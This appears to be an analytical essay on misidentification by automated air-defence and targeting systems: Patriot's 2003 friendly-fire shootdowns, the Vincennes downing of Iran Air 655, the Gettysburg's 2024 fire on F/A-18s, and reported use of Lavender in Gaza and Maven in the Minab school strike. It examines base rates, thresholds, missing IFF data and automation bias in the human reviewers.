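A missile can leave its target less than a minute to respond. For example, a missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second would hit a ship about 83 seconds after the ship's radar detected it 25 kilometres away. To destroy it 10 kilometres out, the ship would need an interceptor there within 50 seconds. An interceptor averaging 900 metres a second takes about 11 seconds to fly that far, which leaves the crew 39 seconds to notice the missile, identify it and launch. Several missiles may arrive together, and no crew could work out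 the geometry for all of them by hand in that time.

Written rules also work better in the sky than on a road. Radar measures an object's position, height and speed directly, and very few things fall steeply at several times the speed of sound. Patriot's computer follows each object as a track and compares its speed, height and path with stored criteria for each type of threat. One type is the tactical ballistic missile, a short-range rocket that climbs high and drops on its target. Another is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so directly threatens the battery's own radar.

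In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to order each launch, while in automatic mode the computer launches at tracks that meet the criteria unless the crew stops it. The two modes differ less in practice if the crew has learned to fire whenever a certain symbol appears. The Pentagon's safety standard puts displays that prompt this response in category 2, alongside semi-autonomous software.

Before firing, the crew can also use identification friend or foe (IFF) to check whether the aircraft is friendly. The battery or ship transmits a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but despite the name, silence doesn't prove that it is hostile. The transponder may be broken or switched off, or the battery may not have the right codes. In Iraq, all coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called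 Mode 1, and military aircraft also had an encrypted one, Mode 4. Patriot's rules counted the lack of an answer as one of the signs of an enemy missile.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

The British board of inquiry into the first loss reported in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, the Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. A US Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the track, got no answer and fired. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

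The computer had applied its criteria correctly, but they were very broad because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. An ordinary descent towards the airfield was enough to meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Identification failed on both sides. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 IFF before engine start and found it working, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the transponder replied to any interrogation during the mission. The most likely explanation was a failed power supply, which might not have shown up in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times. There were procedures for returning without IFF, but the crew could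 use them only if they knew it had failed.

The battery had a working Mode 4 interrogator but had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. A failed power supply might have disabled Mode 1 as well, but the board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

The codes may have been missing because the battery was isolated. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that a machine was working without people. The shipping delay deprived the crew of the wider air picture, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, and probably made the codes harder to get.

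The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the computer to reclassify it. But waiting is a bad response to a real anti-radiation missile, and the crew could not tell from the screen that this was not one. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told parliament that the battery had followed its rules of engagement for self-defence. The board listed those rules among the contributory causes, because they did not stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft. It also criticised the approach route, which planners had drawn up without considering where the Patriots were.

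### The F/A-18 and the Pentagon's own review

In April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (Arms Control Wonk, *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, conducted the American review. Its full report is classified, and the published summary gives little detail about White's death except that the system had identified the jet as an attacking ballistic missile. This error is harder to understand than the one in the Tornado's case, because a jet and a falling rocket have very different flight paths. The task force warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

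In a third incident, the aircraft fired first. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The pilot's side had also mistaken the battery for an enemy one.

The task force found three general weaknesses. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the members were puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Data did not flow properly between Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships, so a battery could be operating largely on its own. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. That design would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

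SpaceNews took the summary to mean that Patriot had too much autonomy and its operators had too small a part in choosing targets. This reading fits the recommendations, which call for more operator oversight of major actions, but it fits the Tornado shootdown less well, because the crew did decide to launch. A second button or a longer checklist would have given them no new information about the aircraft. They needed the codes, a data link and some practice at recognising false alarms.

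Under the same protocol, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The task force counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life. Stricter criteria or slower crews would have reduced the risk to friendly aircraft but might have let a missile through, at a time when the coalition feared chemical warheads.

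### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

As with the launcher recogniser, the rarity of real targets can make most of Patriot's alarms false. Let p be the share of all tracks that are real threats, d the share of real threats that the system detects, and f the share of harmless tracks that it wrongly flags. Then:

share of alarms that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The top line represents the real alarms, and the bottom line also includes the false alarms, which come from harmless tracks and so increase with the number of those tracks.

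In the Iraqi figures, if each sortie counts as one track and the nine missiles are added, p is 9 in 41,009, or about 0.02 per cent. A system that detected every missile and wrongly flagged one friendly flight in 1,000 would raise nine real alarms and 41 false ones, so only 18 per cent of its alarms would be real. For nine alarms in ten to be real, it could wrongly flag no more than one of the 41,000 flights. In a battle with as many enemy missiles as friendly aircraft, a system with the original error rate of one in 1,000 would be right in 99.9 per cent of its alarms. If a crew learned to trust the software in exercises full of incoming missiles, that trust would have been misplaced in Iraq.

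For the same reason, a missing IFF reply is weak evidence that an object is hostile. If one friendly flight in 100 had a transponder that didn't answer, 410 friendly flights would have given no reply. All nine missiles gave no reply either, so about 98 per cent of the objects that didn't reply would have been friendly.

The Defense Science Board estimated that, with 41,000 flights and about 60 Patriot fire units, including those of four allied nations, there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could kill someone. If every unit had observed every flight once, there would have been 2.46 million observations. At one dangerous error per million observations, the expected number of errors would be about 2.5, and the chance of having none during the war would be about 9 per cent.

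That calculation is too simple because it treats each observation as independent. Many batteries never saw a given aircraft, while others tracked it for minutes. A dead transponder also cannot answer any battery on the route, so interrogation by a second battery adds no protection.

The task force describes Patriots engaging nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. That ratio is better than the one in the illustration, but it mixes two types of alarm. The summary lists no real anti-radiation missiles. If Iraq fired none, p for that type was zero, and every alarm of the kind that killed the Tornado's crew was false, however well the classifier worked. This supports the British board's criticism of the criteria, because engineers can stop the system from looking for weapons that the enemy doesn't have, even though they can't reduce the number of friendly aircraft.

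### An airliner that was climbing

The Vincennes's computer had the right information, but the crew reported the opposite. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry for US Central Command, showed this in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), using the ship's recordings of its radar data and most of its operators' button presses. The inquiry did not have access to the wreckage or the airliner's flight recorders.

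On the morning of 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's military also used the airport and had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The airliner stayed inside its air corridor, climbed steadily and transmitted a civilian transponder code throughout. Seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from the Vincennes hit it at 13,500 feet.

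The first error was in identification. The officer responsible for identifying aircraft selected the new track on a separate IFF console and saw a military code, Mode II-1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. But the console picked up replies from an area that the operator had to move by hand to follow the aircraft, and the officer had left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there, helped by atmospheric conditions that carried radio signals unusually far. The main Aegis computer never assigned that code to the airliner. The officer nonetheless announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal circuit, and another operator put the label on the large display in front of the captain.

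The second error came in the last minute or so, when the petty officer coordinating the air picture repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The air-warfare officer beside the captain could have checked the altitude on a screen directly in front of him, but passed the report on. He explained afterwards that he had no reason to doubt the people making it. Captain Will Rogers, who was mostly watching the gunboats, depended on what others told him because the large display could not show altitude in real time.

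Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which he decided that the aircraft was an attacking fighter and then unconsciously made the data fit. Fogarty also thought that the petty officer might have misread the screen, or called out ranges that others took for heights. The range was falling at the time. Some of the crew later remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's height as it fell, about half a minute after the missile struck.

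A mix-up between tracks may also have played a part. The airliner's track number was first 4474 and then 4131. By the final minutes, 4474 belonged to another aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots, and one operator called up that track for five seconds. The identification officer recalled the airliner's speed as 445 knots, but it was about 380. Fogarty found no sign that two aircraft had shared the number 4131 and ruled out a crossover in the data link. An operator could still have looked up the old number, but the close match in speed may be a coincidence.

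The captain of the Vincennes had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire. During that time a gun jammed, and the ship turned so hard at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell from the consoles. One officer told the captain that the aircraft might be a commercial one, and he raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had already judged the same aircraft harmless, and some of the crew there were shouting that it was an airliner. The Vincennes broadcast warnings without clearly identifying which aircraft they were for, and the Iranian pilot, busy with the climb, was probably not listening to the distress frequency.

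Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought that the last report of it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that one piece of information would have settled the matter with so little time left. Crist has the better argument. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away but held off because the ship detected none of a fighter's radar emissions, so he was still weighing evidence. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. The investigation concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

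Crowe's first public account had repeated the crew's mistakes and would have been hard to disprove without the tapes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that he had described the aircraft as diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its corridor.

Aegis's sensors were accurate, but its design contributed to the error. Its designers never intended it to identify types of aircraft, and its displays left the crew to combine altitude, speed and identity while under fire. The base rate also made the crew's conclusion less likely, since at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the region's air-traffic control centre in Oman in one week that July. But few of those flights took off from a military airfield and flew towards a warship in a gunfight. The captain therefore had good reason to be more suspicious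 than the regional average would justify, but this made it more important to read the altitude correctly.

### The Gettysburg's missing friends

Early on 22 December 2024, the Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The ship's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that the carrier's aircraft had just attacked. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

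Unlike the Vincennes, the Gettysburg lacked data it should have had. Link 16, the radio network through which American ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the IFF system had several kinds of intermittent fault, including showing old replies and failing to match replies to the right track. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar.

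The crew on duty did not know that IFF wasn't working and believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Their displays labelled the two jets "unknown", and an unknown object approaching during a missile attack looked like a missile. As with the Tornado, an undetected fault led a crew to treat missing information as evidence of an enemy.

People on other ships could have corrected the mistake. A legal officer with the strike group noticed that friendly tracks had appeared where the supposed missile was, and then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire. The Gettysburg was responsible for the group's air defence but had operated with it on only seven of the previous 45 days, and its crew had not helped plan that night's strikes.

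Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the investigators judged the captain's decision to fire imprudent, given the information he had. Fogarty had reached the opposite conclusion about Rogers, who also acted on false information. Fogarty asked whether the decision was reasonable given what Rogers' crew had told him, while the later investigators also considered what the Gettysburg's captain could have found out and corrected, including the condition of his IFF and the weaknesses of his crew. The later standard is a fairer test of command, but it makes the manufacturer's part in the failure easier to overlook. The Navy's public summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little training together, weak backup on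 the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, and doesn't mention the equipment. Yet a Navy official told reporters that the Navy had found the IFF problem "across the board", not only on the Gettysburg, and had to fix the software.

Crew and machine failed in different ways in the three cases with detailed public findings. Patriot gave its crew a wrong classification, and they accepted it, as they had been trained to do. In 1988, the Aegis system on the Vincennes measured the airliner's height correctly, but the crew stopped reading it. In 2024, the second Aegis ship's systems did not make clear that identification data were missing, and the crew filled the gap with an assumption. A rule to trust the computer less would have helped the Patriot crew in Kuwait, but it would have done harm on the Vincennes because the computer's height data were correct.

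### Remedies, and whether they worked

To address the hidden fault, the RAF officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that every type of IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. A check in flight is better than one on the ground because it would reveal a transponder that failed after engine start, although it would miss one that failed later in the flight.

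For Patriot, the American task force wanted a repaired Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft, better data links, and new software, displays and training that would give operators more control. Some of this was to come with MEADS, a newer system developed with European firms. The Pentagon planned to merge Patriot completely into MEADS by about 2015. In the 2013 fiscal year, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, recorded four Patriot test flights and one MEADS flight, so the merger was still far from complete two years before the planned date.

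It is hard to prove from combat experience that such remedies work. The 2003 rate was two losses in 41,000 flights. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate had fallen below that, the Army would need about 61,500 further flights near Patriot batteries, in conditions as dangerous as those in Iraq, without a single mistaken shootdown. A few years without one therefore show very little. Simulation can supply enough flights, and in its assessment for 2005 DOT&E said that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators that load the system with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. This is the right kind of test for a base-rate problem, provided that it also includes aircraft with broken transponders and batteries with missing codes.

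After the Vincennes incident, Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the large display and find a way for the IFF console to follow the selected aircraft automatically. He also wanted crews to train against drones flying like airliners, and radio warnings to include the intended aircraft's transponder code so that its pilot could recognise them. Crowe added that the display should show whether a contact was ascending or descending. The Secretary of Defense approved the report for action. These changes would have made each of the main errors less likely, and they are better than telling operators to be more careful because they also help operators who are tired.

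The Navy has spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis since the Gettysburg shootdown and has begun 15 training initiatives, officials told The War Zone. They praised how quickly the manufacturers corrected software but gave no figures for how often the system now fails to identify a friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board's task force heard a briefing in 2004 on Mode 5, the encrypted IFF successor to Mode 4, yet twenty years later one of the Gettysburg's recurring faults was that its displays did not show Mode 5 replies. Mode 5 may well be better than Mode 4, but it can't protect a pilot if the person deciding whether to fire doesn't see the reply.

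### What carries over to learned systems

The base-rate formula applies to any classifier. A neural network that distinguished jets from missiles better than Patriot's rules did would have a lower f, which could save lives. But its developers would have to measure f on friendly aircraft flying as they do in the war where the system is used. Patriot's criteria were based on missiles from around the world, and its protocol was designed for a mass attack. Both were poorly suited to Iraq. In a learned system, engineers would now call this kind of mismatch distribution shift.

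Missing data can also endanger learned systems. If developers trained a network on recordings in which nearly every friendly aircraft answered IFF, the network could learn to treat silence as a strong sign of an enemy. It would do well on similar test recordings but fail when a friendly aircraft's transponder lost power. Developers can test for this by deleting the IFF replies from recordings of friendly flights and counting how many of the flights the network then classifies as hostile.

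Correcting the fault in a neural network would be harder than it was with Patriot. The British board could establish which criteria the Tornado had met and find them too broad. An engineer can narrow such criteria and work out in advance which tracks will no longer meet them. To correct a network, the engineer would have to retrain it on better examples and then retest it on the flights it used to classify correctly, because retraining can change those classifications too.

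## Lavender: target lists that people approve

Lavender is an Israeli military system that reportedly used machine learning to score people in Gaza for likely links to armed groups. Officers who used it say that the human check on its targets was often a formality. A human check should work better here than it did for the Patriot and Aegis crews, who had seconds or minutes to judge one track, because officers approving a list of people to bomb can in principle spend hours on each name. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender's use comes from anonymous testimony, and the Israeli military disputes the central claims.

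### How the system reportedly worked

The first account was *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. It drew on accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. They said that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer built the case against each one by hand. After the attack, they said, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, and Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

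According to the officers, developers trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, to identify characteristics they had in common. It then looked for these characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. The army chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. A second system, called "Where's Daddy?", signalled when a listed person had entered their family home, which the air force could then bomb.

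Nobody outside the military knows which features Lavender used. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described a similar "target machine" in a book published under a pen name in 2021. According to Abraham, the book's examples of features include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. These signs may accompany membership in a militant group, but war can make them much more common. People whose homes have been destroyed change address, and they lose phones or give them to relatives. If a model had learned such signs from peacetime data, the war would have caused a distribution shift.

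Some of the training examples may also have been mislabelled. A source who worked with the data science team told Abraham that the training set included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. A model trained on civil defence workers' phone records would learn to give other civil defence workers high scores, and testers who used the same labels would count those scores as correct.

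### The denial and later evidence

The military replied on the day of publication. In the statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it denied using any AI system to identify "terrorist operatives" or predict who might be one. It told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives eligible for attack, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). It also said analysts must examine each target independently, according to The Conversation.

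In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, "Col. Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, had already described something very close to what the military denied. He spoke of a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that the army had used it in May 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said in footage that Abraham obtained. Ranking people this way is a prediction of who is a militant, even if the system's users call it a database. Yoav also insisted that people make the final decisions, and the lecture does not show how officers used such a system after October 2023.

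The argument resumed in September 2026 with the documentary *NAZA*, directed by Abraham and Szor (2026) and named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. They say they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. They had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations, so the film is only partly independent of that reporting. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe.

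Israeli officials later gave a somewhat different answer from their 2024 one. Unnamed security officials told the news site ynet that the military does use various algorithms for "incrimination", its term for building a case against a target. *הטכנולוגיה שבמוקד סערת נז"א, והטענה המופרכת בסרט* (בן קימון, 2026) reports that the officials insisted at least two people are involved before any strike: an intelligence officer, who approves the target, and then a commander in the operations branch, who approves the attack. The officials spoke about algorithms in general, so they did not confirm Lavender's scores or the short reviews. But their answer shifted the dispute from whether software helps to incriminate people to how much the people who approve its results add.

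Some of the 2024 figures look better supported than they are because they have been widely repeated. Ynetnews repeats the 90 per cent accuracy figure from The Guardian, which had received the same officers' testimony from Abraham. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to them, although it suggests that the evidence points to speed rather than accuracy. The legal analysis discussed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), netzpolitik.org's interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, finds that Lavender violates international humanitarian law, but because the system is secret, that finding can be no more reliable than the reports of how officers used it.

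### What happens when the threshold moves

Someone has to set the score above which a person becomes a target. Suppose a model scores a million people, of whom 10,000 are members of an armed group. The figures below are invented, but any imperfect scoring system that ranks members above most other people will behave similarly.

| Threshold | Members listed | Others listed | Length of list | Share of list that is wrong |
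|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5,000 | 495 | 5,495 | 9% |
| 80 | 7,500 | 2,970 | 10,470 | 28% |
| 70 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 | 52% |

At a threshold of 90, the model wrongly lists one in 2,000 non-members. At 70, it wrongly lists one in 100, and more than half the people on the list are non-members because of the same base-rate effect as in the Patriot example.

Each time the threshold is lowered, the added names have a higher error rate than the list as a whole. Lowering it from 90 to 80 adds 2,500 members and 2,475 non-members, so about half the new names are errors. Lowering it again adds 1,500 members and 6,930 non-members, so about four in five are errors. An accuracy figure measured at one threshold therefore provides very little information about the people added at a lower one.

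According to Abraham, the army did lower the threshold. A senior officer, "B.", said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that commanders constantly demanded more names. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, he said, the machine started to flag police officers and civil defence workers. He also said that the list peaked at 37,000 people and that the number changed constantly with the threshold. A commentary from West Point's Lieber Institute instead gives the figure as "at least 37,000".

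### What the 10 per cent measures

Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged 90 per cent of the results correct, and the army then approved the system for widespread use. If the same error rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, 3,700 were there by mistake.

That number is imprecise. A sample of 300, for example, would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. That range would apply only to the threshold and definition in use when the staff drew the sample. If the army later lowered the threshold, the error rate almost certainly rose. The 3,700 figure is also not a count of deaths, since the air force did not attack everyone on the list.

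The meaning of "correct" matters more than the margin. Abraham describes the sample as a check of whether people were affiliated with Hamas, but elsewhere says that the 10 per cent were not members of its military wing. These tests differ because Hamas also governed Gaza, so a person affiliated with it could be a clerk or a police officer. If the staff counted such people as correct, more than 10 per cent of the list were not fighters. The staff were also comparing the machine's answer with their own reading of the intelligence, and where that intelligence was wrong, both could make the same mistake.

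Checking affiliation also cannot show whether the listed person was in the house when the bomb fell. Sources told Abraham that several times a house was bombed when the target was not inside, because officers had not verified his location in real time. The check does not count the members the system missed either, which is the error a commander would probably worry about most.

The largest omission is the other people in the building. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. A senior military source interviewed by בן קימון disputed figures of that size, saying that the permitted number rises with the rank of the approving officer but reaches only a few dozen. He also said there was no basis for one film witness's claim of an approval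 for 500 deaths.

Suppose a force makes 100 such strikes, ten of them on people listed by mistake, and each strike also kills three bystanders. The strikes would kill ten misidentified people and 300 bystanders. If a perfect classifier had prevented the ten mistaken strikes, it would have saved those ten people and 30 bystanders, but the other 270 bystanders would still have died. Wood (2026) notes in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that a system may find enemy vehicles reliably without taking account of the civilians near them. Lavender's reported accuracy likewise covers only the identification of targets, and the limit on bystander deaths had to be set in another part of the process.

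### What a 20-second review can catch

One of Abraham's sources said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the person was male. At that pace, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Other officers may have been slower.

Checking a target's sex can reveal that a man's phone now belongs to his wife, but it cannot reveal the other mistakes the sources described, such as listing a police officer, a militant's male relative, a man who shares a name and nickname with an operative, or a man using an operative's old phone. Even if half of the 3,700 mistaken entries were women, which seems unlikely, a perfect check would leave 1,850 men wrongly on the list.

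Abraham's sources said that the army did not require officers to check why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence, and essentially asked them to treat the machine's answer as an order. If that is accurate, the reviews were short mostly because of policy rather than automation bias, and training officers to be more sceptical would have achieved little without a change in their instructions.

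Lack of time only partly excuses the short reviews. Reviewing every name for half an hour would take 18,500 hours, which 100 officers working ten hours a day could finish in under three weeks. One source defended the short reviews by saying that a junior militant was not worth an officer's time and that the army had to accept the margin of error. This defence rests on a judgement about how much a mistaken death matters, which a faster computer would not change.

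### Experiments on automation bias

A longer review helps only if reviewers are willing to overrule the machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, received advice they were told came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers described some advisers as highly competent and others as less so.

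People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to defer to it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Harder tasks and a more impressive description of the adviser also affected how often people switched. This is a problem for armed forces because a short introductory course could move officers from mild distrust of AI to overconfidence in it.

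The task in Holbrook and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) was closer to approving a strike. More than 500 volunteers, some of them students in a laboratory and the others online, played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight pictures for under a second each, with symbols marking them as enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to say whether it showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave its answer, and the volunteers could change theirs before deciding whether to fire. The researchers had first shown them photographs of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously.

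The robot's advice was random. When it disagreed with the volunteers, they reversed their answer in more than half of cases. Their first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, but after a disagreement they were right only about half the time. A physical robot was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and the most humanlike version was only modestly more persuasive than the least humanlike.

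Unlike intelligence officers, these student volunteers had no training, no experience with the system and no commander to answer to, and their choices put nobody's life at risk. The pictures also vanished before the volunteers could study them, while an officer can open a file and read it. Trained officers might therefore do much better. They might also do worse, because they may have a quota to meet and may have seen the machine be right hundreds of times in a row.

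Experts also trust faulty automation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put experienced airline pilots in a flight simulator and gave them a false automatic warning of an engine fire. The pilots shut the engine down, although its other instruments showed nothing wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was also trained, and had been taught to trust the software. The experiments cannot give an error rate for officers using Lavender, but they make it unsafe to assume that a person who is free to reject a recommendation will usually reject the bad ones.

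### The case for such systems

Defenders' best argument is that software can combine far more intelligence than any analyst can read. A man's name might match an operative's while his address, contacts and movements do not, and a program can compare all of them at once. B., who was critical of the volume of bombing, told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. In The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, cyber-intelligence specialist Matías Rott said that AI can also help planners choose a weapon and a direction of attack that put fewer neighbouring buildings at risk.

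Under some conditions it may be reasonable to defer to the machine. Suppose that 10 per cent of 37,000 names are wrong and that an independent reviewer judges any name correctly 70 per cent of the time. The reviewer would remove 2,590 of the 3,700 mistaken names but also 9,990 of the 33,300 correct ones. The share of errors on the list would fall from 10 to about 4.5 per cent, but the list would lose almost a third of the real operatives. A commander who counts both kinds of mistake equally would skip the review. However, leaving a wrong name on the list is the worse mistake, because a strike on the wrong man can kill him and his family, whereas a wrongly removed operative can be put back on the list when better evidence arrives.

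Cross-checking is also weaker when the data share an origin. If a phone has changed hands, its location, contacts and WhatsApp groups may all point to the operative who used to own it, and the program would then count one mistake as several agreeing signals. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. More data of that kind would make a score look more reliable without making it more accurate.

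The other defence is that people make the decisions. Grobman (2026) argues in *NAZA's allegation of a system* that software supplies inputs to decisions and does not make them. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that trained air force and legal officers take part, and that the air force sometimes redirected missiles in flight when civilians appeared. Abraham's own 2024 investigation mentions a check of expected civilian harm before strikes. If these accounts are right, people did stop some attacks, but checking how many civilians are nearby does not establish whether the target is the right man.

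A second approval catches more mistakes if the second officer examines the evidence. If two officers each independently miss half of the mistaken names, a quarter get through. If the second only checks that the first has signed, half get through, and if neither checks the evidence, all of them do. All three arrangements fit the statement that at least two people were involved. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion article that accuses Israel of genocide, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that a human signature shows very little when officers approve targets in seconds. The army said that it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than 400 a day, but that total was not limited to people Lavender had marked.

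The military could test its claim without revealing how the software works. It could insert names it knows are wrong into the officers' queue, block any strike on those people, and count how many names the officers reject. Its records should also show how long each review took, how often officers refused a name, and what the threshold was that day. If officers refused almost no names on a list with a known error rate of 10 per cent, it would mean that they were approving the mistakes too.

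## Maven and the strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible. American forces were planning strikes with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from Palantir. The evidence so far suggests that the strike resulted from an outdated record rather than, as many people assumed, from Maven's AI mistaking the school for a military target. People had listed the building as part of a naval base, which it once was, and nobody corrected the entry. Lavender, by contrast, reportedly inferred who was a militant. The remaining dispute is about how far reliance on Maven kept anyone from noticing the error.

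### What the system does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. "Maven" now refers to a set of models that mark objects in images and to the Maven Smart System, the platform where users see those marks and plan attacks.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the platform, partly from unpublished Palantir documents. Maven combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models search the video and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts review the labels. When a user selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft and missiles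 that could attack it, using limits such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Language models summarise documents and answer typed questions. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said staff used to do this work in eight or nine systems and move each detection between them by hand.

Maven is used in most steps from detection to assessment, although a person still orders the strike. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that officials said they relied on it in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

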